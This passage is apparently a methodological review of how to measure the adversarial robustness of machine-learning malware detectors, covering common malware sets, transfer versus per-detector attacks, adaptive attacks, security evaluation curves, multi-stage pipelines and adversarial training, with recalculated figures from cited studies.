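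The nine configurations were the undefended detector, six variants trained on PGD examples and two trained on MalGuise examples. All eight defended variants were trained on altered versions of the newer files. The PGD variants differed in the size of the changes made to training files and in how the older files were treated: left unaltered ("clean"), altered to cause classification errors ("adv"), or altered to move the model's output away from its original value ("kl"). One MalGuise variant was trained with the older malware unaltered, and the other with altered versions in its place.

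The table gives the ASR on the common malware set and the TPR on all unmodified test malware. The figures are averages over the five windows, and the ASRs are also averages over the three FPRs.

| Configuration | ASR, stronger PGD | ASR, MalGuise | Clean TPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD-trained, small changes, clean | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| PGD-trained, small changes, adv | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
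| PGD-trained, small changes, kl | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% |
| PGD-trained, large changes, clean | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% |
| PGD-trained, large changes, adv | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| PGD-trained, large changes, kl | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% |
| MalGuise-trained, clean | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise-trained, adv | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

The last variant has the lowest ASR against MalGuise, and had the lowest in 12 of the 15 combinations of month and FPR. Anyone choosing by the MalGuise column alone would pick it, but it flags only 31.3% of unmodified malware, less than half of what the undefended detector flags. The variant that left the older malware unaltered has an ASR of 5.1% and a TPR of 70.0%, almost the same as the undefended detector's TPR.

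Li and colleagues avoid that mistake and recommend the variant with the 5.1% ASR. It also took less time to prepare and train, at 0.76 hours per monthly window against 18.4 hours for the other. They attribute the collapse in TPR to the older training malware. MalGuise makes changes specific to each program, so the model learned little that applied to other files when it trained on the altered versions in place of the originals.

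Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. PGD at either strength got every sample in the common set past both MalGuise-trained variants, as it did with the undefended detector. Against MalGuise, the PGD-trained variants had ASRs of 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector. These differences are too small to rank the variants, because the standard deviations between windows were about 7 to 14 percentage points.

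Protection did not always extend to a stronger version of the same attack either. The weaker PGD attack had ASRs of 28.6%, 3.2% and 3.7% against the three variants trained on small changes, while the stronger one had ASRs of 99.9%, 75.9% and 86.7%.

### What the common malware set corrects

Comparing detectors on a shared set of samples can help. Suppose detector A flags all 500 samples that detector B flags, plus 400 harder ones. The attack gets all 400 harder samples past A, but only 50 of the other 500. On the 500 samples that both detectors flag, A's ASR is 10% and B's is 20%. A's overall ASR is 50%, mainly because it includes the 400 harder samples, which B missed even without an attack. Restricting the comparison to the shared samples removes this penalty for detecting more.

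ASR can also differ widely between detectors on this set, even though it contains only malware that all nine configurations recognise. To check their copy of MalGuise, Li and colleagues ran it against MalConv at an FPR of 1%, using malware from their common set, and got an ASR above 90%. The ASR for the undefended AdvDA averaged 12.9%. Li and colleagues think AdvDA's image network dampens small local changes to a file, whereas MalConv reads the bytes directly. However, MalConv was not one of the nine configurations that defined the set, so its ASR may include malware that it missed before the attack.

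### What it leaves out

A sample enters the common set only if every detector flags it, so the set tends to consist of malware that is easy to detect. Li and colleagues call it conservative for this reason. The set tends to exclude borderline samples, which are the easiest to push below the threshold. A detector's ASR is therefore often lower on the common set than on all the malware it flags.

The set cannot contain more samples than the weakest detector flags. The following table shows how small the sets were.

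| Test month | Malware collected | Common set at 0.5% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 2% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| August | 1,613 | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 1,337 | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 1,444 | 85 | 332 | 482 |
| November | 1,210 | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 1,302 | 130 | 224 | 359 |

On average, the common set contained about 20% of a month's malware, while the undefended detector flagged about 70%. Much of that gap probably comes from the MalGuise-trained variant with a TPR of 31.3%. Without that variant, the set could have been considerably larger, and the other eight configurations could have had different ASRs with the same detectors.

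Adding a weak detector can even reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose two detectors both flag the same 800 samples, and the attack gets 200 of them past the first and 160 past the second. Their ASRs are 25% and 20%. A third detector is then added that flags only 100 of the 800, so the ASRs are now computed on those 100. If the attack gets 5 of them past the first detector and 20 past the second, the ASRs become 5% and 20%. The first detector now looks better, although neither detector has changed. For the same reason, ASRs from two studies are not comparable when each study computes them on its own common set.

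The ASR is also imprecise on the smallest set, 54 samples in September. Three evasions would give an ASR of 5.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 15%. The same ASR on the largest set, 541 samples, would have an interval of about 4% to 8%. The gap between the two MalGuise-trained variants, 5.1% and 3.2%, is the equivalent of one sample in 54.

The 15 combinations of month and FPR come from only five separate months of malware, so pooling them helps less than the number of results suggests. Raising the permitted FPR lowers each threshold, so a sample in the common set at 0.5% is also in that month's sets at 1% and 2%. However, both variants are tested on the same samples, so a tester can compare their verdicts sample by sample, which is more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals.

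The set of attacked malware also differs between FPRs within one study. Against the weaker PGD attack, the "clean" variant trained on small changes had an average ASR of 40% at an FPR of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. A higher FPR means a lower threshold, which makes evasion harder because the attacker has to push the score further down. But the threshold also affects which malware is attacked, and the averages do not separate the two effects.

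### Why the formula does not work on the common set

The TPRs and ASRs in the table of nine configurations can't be combined into valid robust detection rates, because the formula needs the ASR on all the malware that a detector flags, and Li and colleagues measured it on only part of that malware. Combining them would give invalid rates of 66% for the variant with 70.0% TPR and 5.1% ASR, and 30% for the one with 31.3% TPR and 3.2% ASR.

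In the earlier example, detector A has a TPR of 90% and an ASR of 10% on the common set. Multiplying the TPR by (1 − ASR) gives a robust detection rate of 81%, but the actual rate is 45% because the attack succeeded on all 400 flagged samples outside the common set.

Let *c* be the share of all malware that belongs to the common set, ASR_c the success rate on it, and ASR_r the success rate on the rest of the malware that the detector flags. The correct formula is

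robust detection rate = *c* × (1 − ASR_c) + (TPR − *c*) × (1 − ASR_r).

The simple product is correct only if the two success rates are equal. ASR_r is unknown, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. With *c* at about 20%, this puts the robust detection rate between 19% and 69% for the variant with a TPR of 70.0%, and between 19% and 31% for the variant with a TPR of 31.3%.

These ranges overlap, so the published averages do not prove which variant catches more malware under attack. The first variant would fall below the second's upper limit only if MalGuise succeeded on more than about three quarters of the flagged samples outside the common set. Inside that set, MalGuise succeeded on only 12.9% of samples even against the undefended detector. Li and colleagues' recommendation is therefore probably right, though it relies on samples they did not attack.

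The recommended defence lowers the ASR on the common set from 12.9% to 5.1%, or by 7.8 percentage points. The set holds about a fifth of the malware, so the measured gain is extra detections of about 1.6% of all malware. The defence may well help with the other flagged samples too, perhaps more, but results on the common set don't show whether it does.

### Attacking all malware

A tester can instead draw one set of malware files, use it for every detector, and count any file that a detector missed before the attack as a failure of that detector. The attack success rate then has the same denominator for every detector, and adding a weak detector doesn't change the results for the others.

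An Android malware competition held in 2025 used this method. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe its rules and their winning entry in *DeepTrust*. To qualify, a detector had to keep its FPR at or below 1% on a test set of 5,000 benign apps. The organisers then ranked the detectors in the two adversarial tracks by the share of 1,250 malicious apps that each detector flagged under the strongest attack, which changed up to 100 features. They used the TPR without an attack only to break ties.

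Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, lists the scores for the track in which the attack altered actual apps. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that any malware missed before the attack was also missed after it.

| Detector | TPR without attack | TPR under attack | Implied ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% | 0.8% |
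| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 39% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 11.7% | 85% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.9% | 94% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 3.8% | 95% |

C-PCT has the lowest TPR but still ranks second. It would also rank second by ASR, because the ASRs differ widely and the TPRs are fairly close. On a common malware set, however, C-PCT would have limited the comparison to at most 59.2% of the malware, and readers could not have determined these detection rates from the results.

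Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust leads its nearest competitor by up to 217% in this kind of attack. This figure seems to be the ratio of the listed scores, 77.7% and 35.8%, so DeepTrust flagged 2.17 times as much malware, or 117% more.

The robust detection rate mixes two kinds of failure. A rate of 40% could belong to detector B, which misses half of all malware without any attack, or to a detector that catches all malware when there is no attack. Detector B needs better training on ordinary malware, while the other needs protection against the attack. Reporting the TPR alongside the robust detection rate separates the two failures and lets readers calculate the ASR with the formula.

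The tester also has to decide whether to alter the malware that a detector missed. In the dataset by Košťál and Jureček, EMBER had flagged 56.4% of the seeds, and the ASR on those was 94.8%, so the formula gives a robust detection rate of 2.9%. EMBER's detection rate on all the altered files was higher, at 7.0%, because it caught some programs only after they were altered. The 2.9% applies to an attacker who can check each original first and release it unaltered if it gets through, while the 7.0% applies to one who alters everything without checking.

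Running time is the best argument for a smaller set. *RS-Del* limited its evaluation to 500 files from one dataset and 100 from another because some attacks took hours for a single file. Li and colleagues needed 17.66 hours per window, with 30 processes in parallel, to run MalGuise on about 3,060 older malware samples at three thresholds. At that speed, attacking a full month of test malware would take about eight hours per detector, and attacking five months of it under nine configurations would take roughly two weeks.

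Random sampling reduces the number of attacks needed without favouring easy malware. The tester draws, say, 300 samples before looking at any detector's verdicts, then attacks each detector only on the samples it flags and counts the others as missed. The margin of error for each robust detection rate is at most about six percentage points, whatever the other detectors flag. If the tester also publishes the verdict on every sample before and after the attack, readers can calculate the ASR on any common set.

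## Fixed adversarial sets and attacks run afresh on each detector

Running an attack on every detector in a comparison takes time, even with a few hundred malware samples, so many testers make their adversarial examples once and reuse them. A fixed adversarial set like this usually contains malware altered to evade one particular detector, and every other detector scans the same files. A per-model attack instead starts again from the seed malware for each detector under test.

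A fixed set needs only one scan per file, and anyone can repeat the test years later. Testers can check once whether the altered programs still work, and they can compare two detectors file by file. But the set measures transfer, meaning how often an adversarial example made against one detector also evades another. This is realistic when the attacker has no access to the detector and must practise on a different one. Running the attack afresh on each detector measures how well it resists an attacker who can study or query it, but each detector then faces different files.

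### Source and target detectors

The results of both designs fit in one table, with a row for each source detector *s* and a column for each target detector *t*. Each entry *D*(*s*, *t*) is the share of adversarial files made against *s* that *t* still flags. A fixed set made against *s* fills row *s*, while attacks run afresh on each detector fill the diagonal, *D*(*t*, *t*).

Demetrio and colleagues made such a table for each of six attacks on 104 malware samples, with every threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%. Four of their five neural networks share a basic design and differ in their units (linear or ReLU) and training data (EMBER or a larger private dataset). The fifth is MalConv. They used the EMBER decision trees only as a target, because these attacks need gradients and the trees have none. The table gives detection rates for one of the six attacks, with the diagonal in bold.

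| Files made against | Linear, EMBER | Linear, private | ReLU, EMBER | ReLU, private | MalConv | Decision trees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, EMBER | **11%** | 45% | 56% | 36% | 10% | 96% |
| Linear, private | 61% | **4%** | 57% | 20% | 23% | 96% |
| ReLU, EMBER | 78% | 47% | **24%** | 45% | 27% | 94% |
| ReLU, private | 72% | 18% | 72% | **5%** | 27% | 94% |
| MalConv | 63% | 69% | 61% | 63% | **7%** | 97% |

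The linear network trained on private data flags 69% of the files made against MalConv, the highest rate of the five networks. When attacked directly, it flags 4%, the lowest rate, though only by about one file. The rates include malware that a network missed before any attack, which matters for the two networks trained on private data because they flagged only about half of the malware in the EMBER test set at this threshold.

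The decision trees flagged 94% to 99% of the transferred files across all six attacks. Demetrio and colleagues then ran six query-based attacks directly on the trees, with 3,000 queries per file, and one of them worked. Neither the transferred files nor the other five direct attacks had exposed that weakness, so a failed attack run directly on a detector is only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

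### Keeping only the successful evasions

A fixed set is most misleading when its makers discard the failed attempts. Suppose two detectors, A and B, both flag the same 1,000 seeds, and an attack gets 600 files past whichever detector it targets. When the attack targets A, 150 of the 600 files that evade A also evade B, as do 20 of the 400 that fail against A. The numbers are the same with A and B swapped. If a fixed set keeps only the files that evaded A, A catches none of them and B catches 75%. If it keeps all 1,000 attempts against A, A catches 40% and B catches 83%. When the attack is run afresh on each detector, both catch 40%.

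| Test files | A flags | B flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the 600 files that evaded A | 0% | 75% |
| All 1,000 files made against A | 40% | 83% |
| Only the 600 files that evaded B | 75% | 0% |
| 1,000 files made afresh against each detector | 40% | 40% |

The two detectors are equally robust, but the first and third rows rank them in opposite orders. The zeros result from how the tester chose the files. Including the failed attempts removes the zero but still leaves B with a large advantage, because the attack was aimed at A. The Košťál and Jureček dataset has the same bias against EMBER. It keeps failed attempts, but its makers picked the version of each file that EMBER scored lowest.

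The simplest remedy is to leave the source detector out of the ranking. Detectors that resemble it will still do worse than the rest, so it helps to generate the set against several different source detectors and report results for each source separately.

*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) shows how large the effect can be. It tested transfer between two versions of MalConv, one trained on EMBER and the other on 12.5 million files. Adversarial files were replayed only if they had evaded the version they were made against and the other version had flagged their originals. At most two out of 400 evaded the second version. The 400 seems to count all the seed files, not only those replayed, since the attack never got more than 33% of the seeds past the EMBER version. Two evasions out of 132 replayed files (33% of 400) would still be only 1.5%.

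The version trained on 12.5 million files would look nearly perfect on such a set, but when Suciu and colleagues attacked it directly, up to 71% of the malware it had previously flagged evaded detection.

### The Macquarie University study

*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adversarial samples transfer between three quite different detectors. These were MalConv, ssdeep and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained on some of the EMBER features. Ssdeep is a hash used to recognise files similar to ones in a database. The database contained the test files, so ssdeep identified every unaltered file by design.

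Salman and colleagues ran the same attack program against each detector in turn, then scanned the resulting files with all three detectors. Files made against MalConv lowered its true positive rate from 80.1% to 38.2%, but lowered the random forest's only from 77.1% to 73.8%. They concluded that adversarial programs made for one detector are generally less effective against others.

These figures come from different groups of files, because the researchers discarded any file on which the attack program did not finish. That left 82% of the malware for the attack on MalConv, 56% for ssdeep and 34% for the random forest. Before any alteration, the random forest's TPR was 77.1% on the MalConv group, 84.8% on the ssdeep group and 60.1% on the random forest group. Salman and colleagues also give results for the 606 malware files on which all three attacks finished, which allow a fairer comparison.

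| Malware scanned | MalConv flags | Random forest flags | ssdeep flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 75.7% | 72.8% | 100% |
| Altered to evade MalConv | 39.8% | 61.9% | 97.2% |
| Altered to evade the random forest | 89.3% | 61.1% | 97.5% |
| Altered to evade ssdeep | 76.2% | 66.3% | 10.4% |

The conclusion holds for MalConv and ssdeep but not for the random forest. Files made against MalConv evaded the random forest about as often as files made against the random forest itself, with counts that differed by no more than five files. The direct attack on the random forest may have been weak, because the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of MalConv but only the scores of the other two detectors.

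MalConv also flagged more of the files altered to evade the random forest than of the originals, so an alteration that helps a file evade one detector can make another more likely to flag it.

Salman and colleagues also altered benign files to try to get them flagged as malware. MalConv's accuracy on its full group of files fell from 84.3% to 31.0%, partly because its FPR rose from 8.2% to 81.8%. With only the malware altered, its accuracy would have been 57.6%. Altered benign files belong to none of the three partitions, and a test set that includes them measures resistance to two attacks at once.

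### Newer evidence on transfer

A much larger Android study separates the effect of replaying files from other differences between attacks. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that learns by trial and error which changes to make to an app. They trained it against a source detector, then tested a target detector in two ways. In one, they scanned the apps that had evaded the source with the target. In the other, they ran the same attacker directly on the target, where it could make up to 20 queries per app and received only a benign or malware verdict for each.

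Combining seven kinds of detector with three feature sets and two training years gave 42 source detectors and 42 target detectors, or 1,764 pairs. The table shows the share of malware that evaded the target detector.

| What differs between source and target | Replayed apps | Attack on the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training data from the same year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Kind of detector | 44.7% | 87.4% |
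| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Kind of detector, feature set and training year | 41.3% | 73.0% |
| Average over all pairs | 43.3% | 78.8% |

A fixed set would have missed almost half of the evasions. Part of the gap arises because the direct attack had 20 tries and the replayed apps had one, although the direct attack became more successful than replay within three queries on average. The gap was especially wide for DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. When source and target differed in all three respects, 4.2% of replayed apps evaded DRMD, compared with 41.1% under direct attack. DRMD was the hardest detector to evade by either method, so replay ranked it correctly but greatly overstated its robustness.

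These results confirm that transferred files understate the danger, but the files are not harmless. The 43% success rate is far above the two in 400 that Suciu and colleagues found. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that transfer is more likely when the two detectors use similar models and training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two detectors in the Suciu experiment had the same architecture.

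The kind of attack also matters, but the evidence on it conflicts. Suciu and colleagues used a single-step attack and suggested that stronger, iterative attacks might transfer differently. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that single-step examples transferred better than iterative ones, with transferability scores of up to about 0.8. They think iterative attacks fit the source model too closely.

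Transfer also depends on how much effort goes into the source. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied a model that identifies file types in Google's malware scanning. Under the same limit on changes, attacks on the model itself succeeded 90% of the time, while attacks developed on one retrained copy succeeded 35% of the time. Using more copies closed most of the gap. Results on a fixed set made against one source are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker with more resources, even one who never queries it.

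### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, asks anyone who proposes a defence to test it with adaptive attacks. An older attack may fail for a reason that has little to do with robustness, such as a preprocessing step its designers did not expect, and a small change might make it work again.

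A fixed adversarial set cannot be adaptive towards a defence developed after the set was finished. A new detector that does well on an old set resists the old attack, but its developers still have to test it against attacks aimed specifically at it.

The difference between a fixed adversarial set and a fresh attack is easy to see when a detector uses a second model to set suspicious files aside. An attacker who does not know about the second model may produce files that it easily recognises, while an adaptive attacker looks for files that pass both models. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* reports that under adaptive attack, five detectors each missed more than 90% of the attacked malware after at most ten feature changes.

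McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on adversarial examples and tested them on malware spanning three years. An attacker trained once and never updated evaded the detectors only 0.1% of the time. In a separate test over two years, an attacker with full access to the detectors succeeded on 9.9% of the malware. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the first alone would have suggested near-total protection.

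Nasr and colleagues found that several defences reduced transfer at first, then lost much of their benefit once the attacker knew the method and trained more models with it. The defence they finally chose depends on a secret key. They tested it against attackers who knew everything about the method except the key, and even an attacker with large resources succeeded only 20% of the time at the budget they highlight. It is fair for a test to let the defender keep a secret that is easy to replace, but not to keep the design itself secret. Nasr and colleagues also note that an attacker with full access to the system could still succeed.

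One objection to adaptive attacks is that they make comparisons less even. Each defence needs its own attack, and a defence may look strong because the attacker lacked skill or patience. A tester can reduce this problem by running the same set of attacks on every detector and adding an adaptive attack for each defence. A seed then counts as detected only if the detector flags every altered version of it.

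This worst-case rate can be far below the rate for any single attack. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of the seeds, the worst-case detection rate is 60% when they succeed on the same seeds and 20% when they succeed on different ones. An extra attack can lower the rate but never raise it, so detectors should face the same number of attempts.

Access to the detector's internals does not guarantee a strong attack either. In one experiment by Demetrio and colleagues, an attack that followed MalConv's gradients had little success, because the gradients were mostly zero where the attack could make changes. A version that used only MalConv's scores did better. When an attack with less information does better, the tester should check whether the first attack was weak before concluding that the detector is robust.

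### Detection at every attack budget

A security evaluation curve plots the detection rate against the attack budget. To draw it, the tester records for each seed *i* the smallest budget *b*ᵢ at which the attack succeeds. This is zero for malware that the detector missed from the start and infinite if the attack never succeeds. With *N* seeds, the detection rate at budget *b* is

*R*(*b*) = (number of seeds with *b*ᵢ > *b*) / *N*.

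The curve starts at the TPR and can only stay level or fall, because an attacker with a larger budget doesn't have to use all of it.

Results at a single budget can hide large differences. Suciu and colleagues attacked three versions of MalConv trained on different data. They attacked each version using 400 malware samples that it had flagged. The table shows the share still flagged, by the number of bytes the attack could add.

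| Budget in bytes | Trained on about 8,600 files | Trained on EMBER | Trained on 12.5 million files |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 99% | 87% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 82% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 74% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 67% | 29% |

The two versions with more training data are tied at 500 bytes, but at 10,000 bytes one flags more than twice as much as the other. The version trained on the fewest files seems the most robust at every budget, although its accuracy on ordinary files was 73%, compared with 89% for the version trained on the most.

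That curve is nearly flat because this attack did not work on the model. A second attack reversed the order. At 10,000 bytes, it succeeded on 9% of the samples against the smallest model, 2% against the EMBER version and 1% against the largest. A curve that stays high as the budget grows may mean the attack is weak, so a tester should try another one before calling the detector robust.

Two detectors' curves can also cross. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, the detector AT-MaxMA resisted small changes well, while PAD-SMA did best against large ones. A tester who allowed ten feature changes could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who allowed a hundred. With no limit on changes, the attack got 94.56% of the malware past PAD-SMA, the lowest evasion rate of any detector in that test.

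The maximum attack size used in a test matters especially for detectors trained on adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues trained models to withstand attacks up to a certain size. Larger attacks succeeded almost every time, which a test at exactly the training limit would not have shown.

A budget can also be the set of changes an attacker may choose from, rather than a number of bytes. McFadden and colleagues hardened Android detectors against an attacker who could choose from half of the available changes, then gave the attacker more. The attacker succeeded on 8.7% of the malware with the original half and 91.3% with the full set. The horizontal axis can also show the number of queries, which is more useful to a company that limits how often outsiders can submit files.

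Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes to measure how difficult an attack is and to compare defences. They warn against reading a byte budget as a limit on real attackers, who can alter a file heavily as long as it still does its harm. A curve across byte budgets suits this kind of measurement because the tester doesn't have to claim that attackers will stop at any particular point.

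### Conditions to hold equal in per-model attacks

If the tester attacks each detector separately, the files will differ, so they have to be made under the same conditions, most obviously the same limits on changes and queries. The same limits can still affect detectors differently. The version of MalConv that Demetrio and colleagues attacked reads up to 1 MB of a file, while their other networks read only 100 KB, so the same number of added bytes may fall within the part one detector reads but outside the part another reads. Reporting how much of the change each detector could read would reveal such cases.

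The attackers should also have the same knowledge. Salman and colleagues used gradients to attack MalConv but attacked the random forest without gradients, so MalConv's larger drop may be partly due to the better-informed attack. The benchmark EXE-Bench relies on transferred files for some detectors, which gives them an advantage over any that were attacked directly.

Attacks being compared should all be allowed the same changes. McFadden and colleagues followed this rule when comparing their attacker with three published Android attacks. They also tested an attacker that picked changes at random. When the source and target detectors differed only in their training data, the random attacker succeeded 62.6% of the time, slightly more often than the published attack AdvDroidZero, at 61.5%. Without that baseline, readers might have credited AdvDroidZero's search method with successes that came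 from the permitted changes alone. The test was somewhat hard on AdvDroidZero, though, because its designers had assumed access to the target's scores.

The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of detector. In the same test, DRMD missed 25.2% of the malware under the best of the published attacks on average, and 90.2% under the attacker that McFadden and colleagues developed. Testing with only the published attack would have made DRMD look quite robust.

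A stopping rule determines when an attack ends and what happens to unfinished files. Some attacks stop at the first version that scores below the threshold, while others continue until they use up the budget. Stopping at the first such version tends to leave files just below the threshold, where a slightly different detector may flag them, so the choice of rule matters when a tester plans to reuse the files.

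Under a time limit, an attack can make fewer attempts against a slow detector than against a fast one. Salman and colleagues gave the attack program up to three hours or 20 rounds per file, and discarded files on which it neither succeeded nor ran out of changes to try. Setting the limit in queries instead of hours avoids this dependence on the detector's speed, and counting unfinished attacks as failures at the stated budget keeps all the seeds in the test.

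Seeds should be the same for all detectors, but the choice of seeds still affects the result. McFadden and colleagues used only malware that every detector with the same feature set had flagged, much like the common malware set of Li and colleagues. When they raised the number of antivirus engines required to label an app as malware from two to four, their attacker's average success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The average was also higher for newer malware, at 70.0% for malware from the target's training year and 95.4% for malware from three years later. Two studies with the same attacker and the same kinds of detector can therefore report success rates that differ by 15 or 25 percentage points because their seeds differ.

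Most attacks involve chance, so results can vary between runs. McFadden and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten random starting points and reported the spread, which lets readers see whether two detectors differ by more than this variation.

### A single model or a whole pipeline

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several components, so evading one may not be enough to evade the product. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* that testing a component by itself can understate security if an earlier stage would have stopped the file, and overstate it if an attacker can find files that pass through the entire system.

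Their pipeline has three stages. The first compares a file with 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known benign files. The second is a static detector made of decision trees, and the third is a neural network that classifies the file by its behaviour in an emulator. In the standard version, every file that the trees do not flag goes on to the emulator. In the faster versions, the system accepts a file as benign without emulating it if the trees give it a low enough score.

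Ponte and colleagues compared 37 configurations at an FPR of about 1%. They altered 700 malware samples, with at most 500 queries per attack, and assumed four levels of knowledge:

- The attacker knows nothing about the system and works on a substitute model.
- The attacker knows the signatures but not the later stages.
- The attacker has the decision trees but does not know about the signatures.
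- The attacker has both the signatures and the trees.

In the standard system, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Testing the decision trees alone would have missed this protection, and testing the whole pipeline only against an uninformed attacker might have led readers to assume that the protection would last.

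The comparison between levels is slightly uneven because Ponte and colleagues report worst-case rates and made three groups of altered files for each of the first two levels but six for each of the other two. If every configuration faced all six groups, some of the extra evasions at the higher levels may come from the additional attempts.

In the pipeline tests, attacks also changed the ranking of the configurations. One of the fastest flagged about 96% of unmodified malware at an FPR of about 1%, but it was among the least robust under attack because a file that fooled the decision trees could skip the emulator. Its third stage had been trained on only 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The standard system was the most robust at almost every level of attacker knowledge, but it took at least four seconds per file on average,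 about ten times as long as the others.

Ponte and colleagues attacked the early stages or a substitute and then submitted the finished files to the full system. Nobody attacked the complete pipeline directly, so its results are transfer results. They explain that waiting for the emulator at every query would take too long. The emulator needs about 8.1 seconds per file. If every query reached it and the queries ran one at a time, 500 queries for one sample would take more than an hour, and one attack on one configuration would take about 33 days for 700 samples.

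Their detection rates are therefore upper limits, as they acknowledge. Their claim that this strengthens the comparison between configurations does not follow, because a direct attack might lower one configuration's rate by five points and another's by 40, and we cannot tell from the transferred files which would fall more.

The same caution applies to detectors combined by majority vote. Salman and colleagues combined their three detectors this way, and the vote flagged 94.4% of the 606 unaltered malware files. It flagged 94.7% of the files made against the random forest, 76.4% of those made against MalConv and 54.3% of those made against ssdeep. MalConv and the random forest each flagged more of this last group alone than the vote did. Each of the three attacks targeted a single detector, and an attacker who targeted the vote itself might evade it more often.

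The production system that Nasr and colleagues studied shows why a tester needs to look beyond the malware classifiers. Its file-type model sends each file to a scanner that specialises in that type, and a file that reaches the wrong scanner may go undetected. With Google's permission, the researchers confirmed that this weakness could affect the complete system, and Google has since deployed their defence. Most of their measurements, however, concern the file-type model alone, so the 90% success rate is the share of files given the wrong type, not the share of malware that would have got through. To measure how much malware gets through, a tester has to submit every file to the complete system and record its final verdict.

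## Adversarial training and overlap between training and test data

Adversarial examples can go into a detector's training data as well as its test set. To find out whether such training helps, a tester has to test two detectors, one trained with adversarial examples and one without, on both clean files and altered malware. The training data must not contain the test material in another form, or the detector may simply recognise it.

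### The four scenarios

| | Tested on clean files | Tested on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean files only | How good is the detector when nobody attacks it? | How much altered malware does it catch without a defence? |
| Trained with adversarial examples | How does adversarial training affect results on ordinary files? | How much altered malware does it catch after adversarial training? |

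The two cells in a column differ only in training, so comparing them shows what adversarial training changed. The two cells in a row show how the attack affects one detector, but only if both are detection rates on the same malware, before and after alteration. Accuracy is unsuitable for this comparison because the clean set contains benign files and the adversarial partition has none.

Cells on a diagonal differ in both training and test data, so comparing their scores cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. For example, if an old detector is 92% accurate on clean files and a new one flags 95% of adversarial examples, the old one could still be better at both tasks.

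Even within a column, detectors with and without adversarial training should be compared at thresholds set for the same FPR. Adversarial training usually adds malware to the training data, and a higher share of malware there has much the same effect as a lower threshold. Training a third detector with the same number of extra unmodified malware files would show whether the benefit comes from the alterations or just from more malware.

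### A study that covers all four

In *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 2,381 static features from 134,435 Windows programs. They trained a second network on the same data plus altered feature vectors made from the malware with a simple gradient attack. Their clean test set had 13,494 benign files and 13,541 malware files from other sources. For the adversarial tests, they used five groups of altered programs made against MalConv in an earlier study.

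They published accuracy on the clean set alone and on the clean set pooled with each adversarial group. Subtracting the correct verdicts on clean files from the pooled total gives the detection rate on each group:

| Test files | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean set (accuracy) | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| FGSM padding and slack | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Full DOS | 87.4% | 93.3% |
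| Extend | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Shift | 89.9% | 92.8% |
| GAMMA | 73.7% | 73.4% |

Accuracy on the pooled set of clean and GAMMA files rose from 88.2% to 89.6%, which Lobascio and colleagues count as a gain in robustness. But the whole gain came from the clean files, and the detection rate on the GAMMA files did not rise.

The published precision on the pooled sets is also odd, because it falls when malware is added. The figures are consistent with the researchers having counted missed adversarial examples as false alarms. That mistake would not change accuracy, so the table above would stay the same.

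Part of the improvement on unmodified files may come from a looser threshold. The TPR rose from 84.2% to 88.5%, but the FPR implied by the published precision also rose, from about 0.3% to 0.9%. The cells in a row are also not comparable, because they cover different malware. The first network flagged 84.2% of all unmodified malware and about 90% of the files in most altered groups, but the altered files were made from only some of the malware, and the paper does not report the TPR on the original versions of those files.

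### Variants of one program on both sides

Arp and colleagues use the term data snooping for training with information that would not be available in practice. They found it at least partly present in 73% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. It is often hard to spot because many papers do not describe how they split or normalised their data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading their list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

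Adversarial examples make this problem worse because one seed can produce many similar files. Suppose a tester makes *m* variants of every seed, mixes them all together and puts a random share *p* into the training data. The chance that a given test variant has at least one sibling in training is about

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1).

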